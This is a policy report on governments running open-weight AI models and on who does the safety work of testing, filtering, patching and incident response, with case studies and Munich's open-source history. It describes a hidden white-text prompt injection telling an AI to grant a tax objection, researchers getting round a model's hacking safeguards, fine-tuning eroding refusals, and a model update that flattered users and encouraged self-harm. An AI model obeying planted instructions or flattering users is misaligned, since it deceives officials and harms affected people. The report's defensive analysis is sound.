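# Government adoption of open-weight AI models and its consequences for safety oversight

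## What open weights are and what safety work a vendor normally does

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Ministries, municipalities and public IT agencies have begun to use such models instead of, or alongside, commercial services from companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One common reason is digital sovereignty, a state's ability to choose, run and change its technology without permission from another state or a company. But a company that sells access to a model also tests it, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors for abuse and fixes faults. A downloaded model comes without most of this work, which goes undone unless someone in government takes it on.

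### From weights to an answer

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which generate text. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (2026), a study by van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues at the research organisation TNO for the Dutch Interior Ministry, divides the life of such a model into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of words through a network of calculations and adjusts the network until it predicts the next word in a text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as questions paired with good answers, or people's ratings of earlier replies. At this stage the developer trains the model to reply as an assistant would and, usually, to refuse certain requests. The result is a very long list of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. Inference is everyday use, in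 which a computer uses the weights to work out a reply to a request. This doesn't change the weights, so if a tax official gets a wrong answer, someone has to do further work to correct the problem.

The weights are large files. To use them, an organisation needs serving software, which loads the weights into memory, runs users' requests through them and returns the results. It also needs hardware that can handle the model's size. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, a common format, and 35 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, though the smaller format may reduce accuracy. Van der Weide and colleagues estimate that a model with fewer than 13 billion weights runs on a standard server without special chips, one with 13 to 70 billion usually needs several servers with graphics processors, and a larger one often needs a data centre.

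Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune them further, for instance on a tax office's old letters so that drafts come out in house style. This is one of the main attractions of open weights, but it can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards, the measures that stop harmful output or action. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in the weights. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a limit on which databases the model can reach. The trained safeguards come with the download, but they are fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, cites research in which ordinary, harmless training data eroded them. Standard evaluations often miss such damage, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The tax office may therefore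 end up with a model that refuses less than the one the developer tested, and it may not find out.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers a range of practices. Van der Weide and colleagues sort models into five levels of openness, drawing on the European Open Source AI Index and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework.

| Level | What the developer opens | What stays closed | What a user can do | Examples |
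|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Access through an API, a connection for other programs | Weights, training data, code, architecture | Send requests | GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 3.1 |
| Open code | Training code; weights under conditions | All or part of the data | Train or run a model | Phi-4 |
| Open weights | Weights | Training data and training code | Run and fine-tune the model | Llama 4, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B |
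| Open research | Weights and code | All or part of the data | Run, fine-tune and roughly reproduce the model | DeepSeek R1, EuroLLM |
| Fully open source | Everything, including all training data | Nothing | Reproduce the model in full | OLMo, Apertus, BLOOMZ |

Buyers mostly encounter closed and open-weight models, along with a few fully open ones. The boundaries between these categories are not firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists DeepSeek R1 as an open-weight model, one level less open than the TNO study rates it. Developers also use the word "open" loosely. Many people call Meta's Llama models open source, although they have a restrictive licence and come without their training code.

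Whether a government can download the weights matters most for safety work, because that determines who can run the model, alter it and switch it off. Public training data also matter, but for a narrower purpose. If an office finds that an open-weight model without public training data treats foreign-sounding names differently, it can measure the effect but cannot look up which texts produced it. With Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, it could at least search the training data. However, van der Weide and colleagues judge that fully open models do not yet perform as well as other models.

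### Three arrangements

A model's openness does not determine who looks after it. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of its primer for policymakers, distinguishes the developer, which trains a model, from the provider, which hosts it. Google and OpenAI do both, Meta only develops, and some companies only host models that others have developed. A government can combine these parties in many ways, but most cases fit one of three arrangements.

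- Arrangement A: the government uses a closed model through a vendor's service. The weights stay on machines that the vendor controls, and officials reach them over a network.
- Arrangement B: the government runs an open-weight model on its own servers and pays a company to install and support it.
- Arrangement C: the government downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone, with no contract with anybody about the model.

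The support company in B may be the developer or a firm that had no part in the training. Such a firm has no special insight into the training data and may know little more about the model's origins than its customer does. The work can resemble what TNO does for the first users of GPT-NL, a Dutch model that TNO offers under licence and not as open source. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that a TNO team installs the model on the customer's premises and tests it for three to six months, and that the customer pays for staff hours and the licence.

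Some cases are mixed. A ministry can use a Mistral model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft runs the model even if Mistral has published the weights. For safety work, this arrangement is close to A.

### The work behind a hosted service

What a customer sees of arrangement A is a text box and a bill. Behind them the vendor does at least six jobs.

- Testing before release. Staff and outside testers measure what a new model can do, what it refuses and how it fails, and the company uses the results to decide whether and how to release it.
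- Safeguards around the model. Filters screen requests and replies for harmful content, and permission limits restrict which tools and data the model can reach.
- Watching for misuse. The vendor checks who its customers are, searches usage for signs of abuse and closes accounts that break its rules.
- Correcting flaws. When somebody finds a fault, the vendor changes the filters, the serving software or the weights, and can bring the correction to all its customers centrally.
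- Responding to incidents. The vendor contains a failure, for example by going back to an earlier version, tells those affected and works out the cause.
- Announcing retirement. The vendor gives notice of the date on which it will switch off an old version, so that customers have time to test its successor.

An episode from April 2025 shows several of these jobs at once. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot recall once it has been downloaded.

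The episode is also an argument for open weights, since the vendor's own update caused the trouble. A tax office with its own copy of a model would have kept using the version it had tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counts this as a benefit, describing open weights as "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". It also notes that open release rules out much of what a closed developer can do to detect misuse, improve safeguards and withdraw a model.

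When a tax office adopts an open-weight model, nobody delivers the six jobs along with the files. This is a different problem from the one that much of the writing on open-weight risk covers, which is criminals stripping out the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* attributes the leading vendors' advantage to what surrounds the weights (hosting, safety tooling, compliance work, and the ability to change them all quickly) and concludes that "open-weight models offer none of this by default". Adopters then build it themselves or assemble it from several suppliers. "None" is slightly too strong, because some developers publish test results with the weights, or a guard model, which is a separate model that screens requests and replies. But somebody still has to install the guard model, adjust it to the task and keep it running.

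### One request, under A and under C

Suppose a tax official asks the model to summarise a taxpayer's objection and draft a reply. The taxpayer has hidden a line in the document, in white type on a white page, instructing any AI system to recommend granting the objection. Engineers call this a prompt injection. In developers' own tests, reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

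Under A, the request goes from the ministry's network to the vendor, whose system checks the account and screens the document for known attacks. The vendor's model, which the vendor tested before release, produces a draft, and another filter screens the draft before it appears on the official's screen. The ministry still has to decide which officials may use the service and with which files, and the official has to read the draft. The ministry should also have tested the model on real objections beforehand, because benchmark scores translate poorly to any particular task, as van der Weide and colleagues warn, and the vendor has probably never tested the model on this country's tax objections.

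If the hidden line gets through and the official notices, the ministry corrects the decision and reports the case to the vendor. The vendor can then look for the same trick elsewhere, as far as its contracts allow, and adjust the filter or the model. Every customer gets the fix, and the ministry doesn't have to install anything. The vendor gives notice when it retires that version, and the ministry repeats its own tests on the next one.

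Under C, the request never leaves the government's own servers, which improves the taxpayer's privacy. An IT agency has downloaded the weights, installed serving software and connected it to the official's screen. The developer may have tested the original weights thoroughly before publishing them, but it did not test the agency's compressed or fine-tuned version, and it knew nothing about tax objections. No filter screens the document unless the agency has chosen and installed one. The model returns a draft recommending that the office grant the objection.

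The serving software may have logged the exchange, but the developer cannot see the log, and nobody at the agency is likely to read it unless that is someone's job. If the official notices the problem, there is no support desk to call. The agency can switch the model off, but it has to work out the cause by itself. The developer may already have published a version that resists this trick, but it cannot install that version on the agency's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users adopt their updates. Somebody at the agency has to hear of the new version, test it and install it. The developer may also stop work on the old version without notifying the agency, and that version will run for as long as the hardware does.

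Van der Weide and colleagues list the lack of a central manager among the drawbacks of open models, and ask who then decides on updates and who coordinates when there is an incident. Tse and colleagues write that open release moves "the capacity for oversight and mitigation" from the developer to those downstream. "Capacity" seems the wrong word for the tax office, which gains the opportunity and the burden of doing the work but not the developer's testers and engineers. Elsewhere, the same framework refers to shifting the burden of risk management, which is more accurate.

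The table below shows who does each job under each arrangement. It splits testing and safeguards into two parts each because the government already does part of them under A. "Unassigned" means that no contract or established routine gives the job to anyone, though the law may still make the government responsible for some of it, and a well-run agency can take it on. The entries under B assume a contract that covers the job. If the contract covers only installation and uptime, B is much like C.

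| Safety job | A: closed model, vendor's service | B: open weights, government servers, support contract | C: open weights, government alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each version before supplying it | Vendor | Vendor | Unassigned, beyond what the developer did |
| Testing it on the government's own task | Government | Shared | Government |
| Filters on requests and replies | Vendor | Shared | Unassigned |
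| Limits on who may use the model, and with which files | Government | Government | Government |
| Watching for misuse | Shared | Shared | Unassigned |
| Correcting flaws | Vendor | Shared: vendor prepares, government installs | Unassigned |
| Responding to incidents | Shared | Shared | Government |
| Announcing retirement | Vendor | Vendor | Unassigned |

Arrangement C leaves the most jobs unassigned and gives the government the most control. The government can inspect and alter the weights, keep a version for as long as it likes, and turn the model off without asking anyone. Advocates of open models argue that this control makes models safe, because people outside the developer can find and fix problems quickly without waiting for a supplier. But these advantages depend on someone doing the inspecting and fixing, so having control over a model may not mean being able to keep it safe.

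## Why governments are adopting open-weight models and what they run

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models for every customer worldwide. Advocates of open-weight models had long argued that nobody else can turn off a model you have downloaded, and they now had an example of a provider shutting off models that customers relied on it to run. But several governments had started using open-weight models before June, and some of their reasons for doing so don't require open weights.

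### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency.

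The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept running. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

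The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its tests are right, the order took from allies a capability they could also get from a model that is free to download.

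To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and the service passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

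The models became available again in stages. On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

The immediate damage to public services was probably small, since the models were three days old and no tax office could have relied on them yet. Offices using older Claude models lost nothing. European governments were worried by the precedent, which showed that a customer could lose a model on a Friday evening, without notice, because of a decision in which neither the customer nor the vendor had a say. A better contract would not have helped much, because ENISA's agreement was with Anthropic, which had to obey the US government.

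On the other hand, the customers didn't have to repair anything. An agency running its own copy of a model with the same flaw would have kept its service, but the flaw would have remained until the agency repaired it.

### How European institutions responded

The European Commission first responded diplomatically. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but called these a shared challenge and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission was still working out what the shutdown meant for European users.

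Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, went further the next day. She said that Europe was not a security risk to the United States and that the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that she also called for the swift adoption of a package of laws the Commission had proposed earlier that month. One measure would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate the final texts. The measure is based on a supplier's origin, so a European company selling a closed model could benefit as much as one that publishes its weights.

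The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (15 June 2026) that the "kill switch", the power to cut off a foreign service, was no longer hypothetical. It also argued that open-source AI was under threat because talk of existential risk was being used to justify locking down the most advanced models, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit models and access training data. Yet its proposals are mostly about building capacity: computing power, a European market, recruitment of engineers from abroad, and French and European research on frontier models. By that standard, running someone else's published weights would be a stopgap.

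European researchers also disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder reported that some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. The second group has a point about cost, but after 12 June it has to rely more on trade policy than on contracts.

### Five motives, and what each one requires

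Governments tend to group their reasons for adopting open-weight models under sovereignty, but only some of those reasons depend on holding the weights. Continued access, language support and the freedom to modify a model do. Keeping data in the country requires only local hosting, and much of the expected saving comes from sharing one system among many offices.

The June episode gave governments a stronger motive to adopt open-weight models, which is to secure continued access. A government that has downloaded a model's weights keeps its copy even if the developer is ordered to cut off access. Hosting a closed model locally gives weaker protection, because it usually comes with a licence that can expire or that the vendor can end. Open weights don't preserve access to the best models, however. A ministry that lost Fable 5 and switched to its own copy of an open model would have had a working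 service, but with a different model.

The governments' own papers more often raise concerns about where data goes. Austria's state-owned IT company, the Bundesrechenzentrum (BRZ), runs a language model service on its own premises. Its magazine, *Technologie am Radar* (2026), gives keeping sensitive data inside BRZ as the main advantage and lists encryption and audit logs among the protections. Open weights are the practical choice for this because most of the leading closed models are available only over a network, though a closed model on the same machines would keep the data there just as well. Austria's cabinet paper, the Bundeskanzleramt's *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026), also allows ministries to use AI in the cloud, under security rules, for data that no law or contract requires them to keep confidential.

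The same paper argues that a shared platform would save money by replacing many separate systems, each with its own licences and running costs, and it asks for prices that can compete with the market. Most of this argument would also apply to a shared closed model. Free weights save a licence fee, but not the cost of hardware or staff, and the cabinet approved no extra money for either. Digital Austria's *Ergebnispapier des KI-Konklaves 2026* (2026), which records what the ministries agreed in March, lists further projects and notes that their financing is still open.

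Staffing also comes up in the Austrian case as a reason for using AI of any kind. Kurier's *KI in Verwaltung* (2026) reports that 44% of public employees will retire within thirteen years and that the government plans to refill only every second post. A short-staffed agency has good reason to want an AI assistant, but it may also have too few people to look after it.

Bulgaria is the clearest example of language as a reason to adopt open-weight models. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, built a Bulgarian model called BgGPT by continuing the training of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. Google DeepMind's *INSAIT creates leading Bulgarian-first LLM with Gemma 2* describes the method, Branch-and-Merge, as a way to add knowledge without losing what the model had already learned. INSAIT says that a later version with 27 billion weights outperforms models nearly ten times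 larger in Bulgarian. This is the developer's own assessment, but the general approach is sound, and it requires access to the model's weights. Some vendors of closed models let customers fine-tune them, but customers can't download the resulting model.

An agency needs a model's weights to alter it, but switching suppliers depends mostly on how the agency builds the software around the model. BRZ already alters models on a smaller scale. It is digitising about 500,000 scanned pages of handwritten soil records for the finance ministry, and it keeps tuning the recognition model as it gets more labelled examples. Kurier reports that Austria could replace its current supplier, the French company Mistral AI, but a government could build the same flexibility into a system that used only closed models.

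### Austria: a large target and a smaller number of users

Austria's GovGPT is an assistant for federal staff that drafts texts, summarises documents and answers questions about collections of files. The Chancellery's launch statement of 20 July, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), says that BRZ processes all requests on its own infrastructure, passes no data to third parties and uses none of it for training. The rollout started with the Chancellery, followed by the finance ministry on 21 July and the social affairs and health ministry on 28 July.

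Kurier gave a target for GovGPT of about 250,000 public employees by the end of the year. The launch statement gave a target of more than 180,000 federal staff, with no date. On 26 September a second Chancellery statement, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), put the number of staff with access to GovGPT at about 20,000, roughly a ninth of the smaller target. That figure includes staff who have access but don't use the tool.

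The same initiative includes ida, a chatbot that citizens can already use on government websites. BRZ is also connecting the language model to ELAK, the federal government's electronic filing system, so that officials can ask questions about a whole case file. In July the Chancellery expected this to start at the end of August. In late September it promised a start in the coming weeks and completion by the end of 2026. The connection creates a route for prompt injection, because case files contain documents from outsiders.

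Austria's arrangement is harder to classify. The newspaper Kurier names Mistral as the supplier but doesn't name the model or mention a support contract. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and reserves others for paying customers. If BRZ downloaded published weights and has no agreement with Mistral about them, this is arrangement C, in which a government runs an open-weight model alone. If Mistral supports the installation, it is arrangement B. If the model is one that Mistral licenses commercially, GovGPT is a closed model, though running it on government servers still gives Austria control over where its data goes.

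The division of labour within government is clearer. The cabinet paper leaves ministries responsible for content and decisions, and for the technical design of applications they build themselves. It calls for coordinated operation, security and development of the shared platform, with approval procedures and traceable logs. So the ministries share one platform team, which is an advantage over each office downloading its own model.

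### Bulgaria: open weights with the developer close by

Bulgaria's tax authority, the National Revenue Agency, fits the definition of open-weight adoption much better. Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model* reports that the agency runs its system exclusively on open-weight models and its own hardware. Staff use the system to search tax and social security law and get immediate answers. After a pilot, the agency extended it to its central office and seven regional directorates.

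Daily use by more than 7,000 employees is a goal for the next phase, according to both INSAIT's statement and Digital Watch. In that phase, the agency will adapt the system to specialised tasks and build it into internal processes. Neither source gives the current number of users.

INSAIT developed the system and is working with the agency on it, and Information Services, the national IT integrator, is joining for the next phase. The case therefore belongs under B, with a public institute in the vendor's role instead of a commercial AI company. Because INSAIT trained the model, it knows more about it than most support firms would, but it depends on Google for information about what went into Gemma.

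### Germany: in-house projects beside vendors' platforms

The best evidence of governments working without a vendor comes from the German federal administration. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a public-sector IT research centre at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, studied the administration's language model projects. The institute's summary, *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration*, reports that the projects rely mainly on non-European open-source models hosted on the administration's own hardware, and that in-house systems make proprietary products unnecessary for many typical uses.

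The institute adds that a failure would not endanger the administration's ability to act, because staff use the systems mainly as a work aid. That is more reassuring about an outage than about a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because officials may not notice the errors.

According to heise online's *Study*, a news report on the same research, managers of these projects repeatedly asked for a cloud infrastructure designed for AI, with trained staff, to make operation simpler. They also found the legal rules too complex and felt they lacked legal expertise, which delayed development and discouraged them from publishing their work as open source.

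Two other German projects show how broadly the word "sovereign" can be applied. CityLAB Berlin's *BärGPT* describes an assistant for the Berlin administration that has public application code and uses Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model. A certified cloud provider in Germany operates its database infrastructure, so the city does not run at least part of the system itself. Deutsche Telekom is building what it calls a sovereign AI platform for the federal government, using its own infrastructure and SAP's AI software. Whatever models the platform offers, a company will run the service, so it is close to arrangement A.

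### How many run without a vendor

The table sets these systems side by side. A dash means that no user figure is given.

| System | Model | Who runs it, and where | Users | Stage | Outside help | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovGPT, Austria | Mistral, version not named | BRZ, in its own data centre | About 20,000 with access; target over 180,000 | Rollout since July 2026 | Not known | B or C if the weights are open |
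| BgGPT at the tax authority, Bulgaria | BgGPT and other open weights | Tax authority, on its own hardware | Target over 7,000 a day | Extended use after a pilot | INSAIT and Information Services | B |
| In-house federal projects, Germany | Mostly non-European open models | Federal bodies, on their own hardware | – | In use | Little or none | C, or close to it |
| BärGPT, Berlin | Mistral Small 3.2 | CityLAB Berlin, with a cloud provider | – | Launched | Cloud provider | Mixed |
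| Federal AI platform, Germany | Not named | Telekom, on its infrastructure | – | Announced | Telekom and SAP | Close to A |

Only the German in-house projects clearly come close to running without a vendor (arrangement C), though Austria may be a second case. No system here with thousands of confirmed users is certain to run this way, so the arrangement looks like the exception so far, even among governments that often talk about sovereignty.

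The pattern may differ elsewhere. France has an assistant for officials called L'Assistant, the Netherlands has Vlam-chat, Australia has GovAI, and the city of Vienna has WienKI. South Korean ministries are also adopting AI assistants. A tool with a government's name on it may use a commercially licensed model or one that runs on a company's servers, so the name doesn't show which arrangement the tool falls under.

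Chinese local governments adopted open-weight models early. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks districts in Shenzhen and other cities were installing it on government clouds, often with help from domestic technology companies. Where a company installs and maintains the system, this is arrangement B. Because DeepSeek is also a Chinese company, these governments gain local control without relying on a foreign developer.

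### The capability gap

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and trail the leading closed models by some months. After the June suspension, the German Marshall Fund judged that the most capable Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term but could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 could. It described them as a source of supply that US export controls cannot reach.

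The gap for a ministry is often wider than this. Austria's cabinet prefers European models, which excludes the strongest open ones. Berlin uses a model with 24 billion weights and INSAIT's has 27 billion, while the strongest open models have hundreds of billions or more and need far more hardware. A government that chooses open weights can therefore be months behind, and further behind if it also wants a European model or has limited hardware.

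Much office work, such as summarising a file or finding the right paragraph of tax law, may not need the strongest model, and the Bulgarian results suggest that a small model trained for one language can beat a much larger general one. Cyber defence is different because attackers may have the better model. ENISA sought access to Mythos 5 for a capability that no open-weight model offered.

### Chinese weights and the second dependency

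Critics object, with good reason, that a ministry which leaves an American service for Chinese weights has only swapped one foreign dependency for another. The ministry still relies on a foreign developer for the next version. It usually can't inspect the training data, and it inherits whatever the developer trained into the model, including answers shaped by Chinese censorship. The Commission's June package is meant to reduce dependence on Asian as well as American technology. The German study, according to heise online, calls for models grounded in European values and norms, which switching from American to Chinese models would not provide.

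Advocates reply that the two dependencies differ in kind, because no outsider can switch off a downloaded copy. They are right, and this is a strong answer to the particular fear that arose in June. An agency with its own copy of Kimi K2.7 could have kept using it whatever Washington or Beijing decided that weekend. Likewise, the Bulgarian tax authority's system would still work if Google stopped publishing Gemma, the American model from which Bulgaria's national model was built.

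A government's copy of an open-weight model will become outdated if developers stop publishing their best models, which they may do by choice or because of possible US or Chinese limits on future releases. Self-hosting also requires chips, which were subject to export controls before AI models were. But a government with an outdated model has months or years to find a replacement, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice.

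## What earlier public-sector moves to open-source software showed

Public bodies have run software without a conventional vendor before. Since the early 2000s, cities, states and police forces have replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Munich gave up after fourteen years, the French Gendarmerie has kept going, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein is partway through. Each had to make sure that new releases were tested, security updates installed and failures dealt with, and that this work continued when staff and political leaders changed. A ministry that downloads an AI model takes on much the same work.

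### Munich's LiMux

Munich's council voted to move to open-source software on 28 May 2003. The city had to change operating systems anyway, because Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT 4.0 (Interoperable Europe, *Limux*, 2008). It built its own version of Linux, called LiMux, and used it with free office software, later LibreOffice. Linåker and Muto's study of 16 countries, *Advancing Digital Government through Open Source Indicators* (2025), gives vendor independence and control over upgrades as the main motives for such moves.

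By late 2017, about 18,500 of Munich's city computers ran LiMux and 10,700 ran Windows, according to the city's *Ausplanung des IT-Gutachtens zur Neuorganisation der städtischen Informations- und Telekommunikationstechnik* (2017), the paper officials prepared for the final vote. The city never stopped using Windows because some specialist applications, which departments use for particular public services, ran only on Windows. Thomas Bönig, who later ran the city's IT, told c't (2020) that hardly any of the applications the departments needed were compatible with LiMux. The city therefore had to support both systems, with separate tools and skills for each.

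Three parts of the city government shared the work. A city-owned provider, it@M, developed and operated the systems. Most departments had their own IT unit, which looked after workstations and applications and acted as the intermediary between it@M and the staff. A third office set strategy. Each new release had to go through system testing and acceptance, and it@M had to coordinate its installation with the departments.

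The City of Munich told councillors that a complete software rollout could take up to two and a half years, so different versions ran side by side and some machines had outdated software with security holes and no manufacturer support. Some patches made applications less stable. Projects often lacked a realistic test environment, people who knew how to test, and the means to automate the work.

Munich's staff complained that files in LibreOffice were slow to open, save and print. A newer version, already published and free, corrected faults in formatting and spreadsheets. The city could not simply install it, because too many of its own applications and procedures depended on the old version, so staff went without the corrections.

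### Why Munich went back

When asked years later why it had dropped LiMux, its Linux-based operating system, the City of Munich (2025) gave incompatible documents as a main reason. The city used LibreOffice while the people it corresponded with used Microsoft Office, and files lost their formatting when exchanged. The city also wanted a single operating system, and it couldn't remove Windows because of its specialist applications. Councillors had also heard that other authorities were returning to Windows and that Munich was "the last Mohican".

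Karl-Heinz Schneider, the head of it@M, said there were no "compelling technical reasons" to go back to Windows and that his organisation had fixed the compatibility problems, according to Computing's *City of Munich IT head rejects need for City to return*. He was defending his own organisation's work, but the user survey also suggests that the problems were less serious than the decision implies. The Document Foundation, which promotes LibreOffice, cited the city's review in a statement reprinted as Somos Libres' *Declaración de The Document Foundation sobre ciudad de Munich retroce a Windows*. By its account, between 18% and 28% of users had serious software problems, depending on the application, and 15% had serious problems with Microsoft Office. City officials wrote that trouble with LiMux and the office software was a major reason why most employees were unhappy with IT, which is consistent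 with these figures because people may be dissatisfied without having serious problems.

The consulting firm Accenture carried out the review for the city, and its interim report, *Externe Untersuchung der IT der Landeshauptstadt München (LHM)* (2016), concentrates on organisation. Nobody on the top IT board had the final say, so it could decide only by consensus, and disagreements led to delay or poor compromises. Staff at it@M complained that delivering everything through the departments' units held up new software and corrections. Interviewees said politicians thought that IT didn't work and that it@M and the departments blamed each other. Accenture still considered centralisation the right direction, and found that the structure could deliver basic services such as e-mail and printing effectively.

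Poor organisation also explains faults that had nothing to do with Linux, and it would have made any operating system hard to maintain. Two thirds of the city's applications were more than ten years old, and some dated from the 1980s. The Windows computers didn't meet the departments' needs either. Staff kept much of their knowledge in their heads or in documents that nobody updated. Some posts stayed vacant for long periods, and a newly approved post usually took nine to twelve months to fill.

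Others blame politics. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* points to Microsoft's lobbying, its new headquarters in the city, the election of a mayor friendly to the company, and Accenture's partnership with Microsoft. This evidence is circumstantial, and the claim that Microsoft opened the headquarters to help the city return to Windows is a stretch. But the council did go well beyond its reviewers' proposals, as officials noted. According to The Document Foundation, Accenture had suggested separating applications from the operating system and offering both Windows and LiMux in a basic configuration. On 15 February 2017 the council instead adopted a joint amendment from the two largest parties, the CSU and SPD. The amendment, which the City of Munich reproduces in a later paper, called for one Windows-based system across the city by the end of 2020.

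The most plausible account combines these explanations. Divided responsibility slowed updates, and old software made the document problems worse. The resulting complaints gave politicians who preferred Windows a good argument. Incompatibility was a real problem, but it would have been smaller in a city that could install a new LibreOffice version within months.

### What Munich paid

Estimates of LiMux's cost vary widely depending on who made them. In 2012 the city estimated that it had spent about €23 million, against about €34 million for a move to newer Microsoft software, a saving of more than €11 million. A 2017 petition to keep LiMux repeated the savings figure. In a 2013 study commissioned by Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that LiMux cost about €61 million and that staying with Microsoft would have cost €17 million.

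For its estimate, the city compared LiMux with an upgrade to Windows 7, which would also have required new hardware, while Hewlett-Packard compared it with the older Windows XP and Office 2003. Munich could not have stayed on XP for long, which supports the city's comparison. But the city was judging its own project, and its figure covers only the years before the problems of 2017.

Munich's return to Windows was also expensive. The news report *Windows 10 switchover will cost Linux champion Munich 50m* gave a cost of about €50 million, as part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's IT. Most of the city's detailed figures are confidential. Its public paper lists about €2.1 million for five posts to adapt applications to Windows, but leaves the costs of licences and outside consultants to a closed session. Officials had only a rough estimate of the cost of Microsoft Office and recommended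 an independent audit before a full switch. In June 2018, analysts for the city began comparing the status quo with three ways of switching.

The full council took the final decision on 23 November 2017 (City of Munich, 2017). Officials expected the new Windows system to be ready by 2020 and the changeover to last until the end of 2022. Thousands of LiMux computers would therefore need security updates for up to five years after the council decided to abandon them, and it@M had to retain staff willing to do that work.

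Munich still had to retire old software versions after it returned to a vendor. In 2025 it had to replace about 316 computers because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. When asked whether LiMux might be used again, the city answered that both Linux and its own systems had changed, so resuming from where it left off in 2017 would be laborious and costly.

### The Gendarmerie's GendBuntu

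The French Gendarmerie, a police force with military status, has kept its open-source desktop much longer. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that it switched to the free office software OpenOffice in 2005 and started GendBuntu, its own version of Ubuntu Linux, in 2008. The stated reasons were cost and flexibility. Changing the office software first helped, because officers could get used to it while still working on Windows.

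The Gendarmerie ran GendBuntu on about 37,000 computers by 2013 and about 103,000 by mid-2024, or 97% of its workstations. In 2013 it estimated that the move had cut its total cost of ownership, which includes support as well as licences, by about 40%. The force had good reason to present the project as a success, and the number of machines still running GendBuntu after sixteen years is stronger evidence of that than its own estimate.

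The Gendarmerie's central IT service adapts Ubuntu to the force's needs, tests releases and distributes updates. Most of the security fixes come from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and from the many companies and volunteers who maintain Linux components. The service's own support staff handle failures. The project has continued under several French presidents and governments.

The force had an organisational advantage over Munich. It has a single chain of command and its stations do broadly similar work, so its IT service can install a release without first persuading a dozen departments. This probably explains part of the difference, though two cases are too few to establish that.

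### Schleswig-Holstein's second attempt at the German problem

Schleswig-Holstein's plan to move to open source covers about 30,000 workplaces and includes office software, operating systems, cloud services and telephony. The state announced its intention in a 2020 report and in 2024 announced what it called a digitally sovereign IT workplace. Sarkar lists control over data, investment in the local economy and the high cost of existing products among the reasons.

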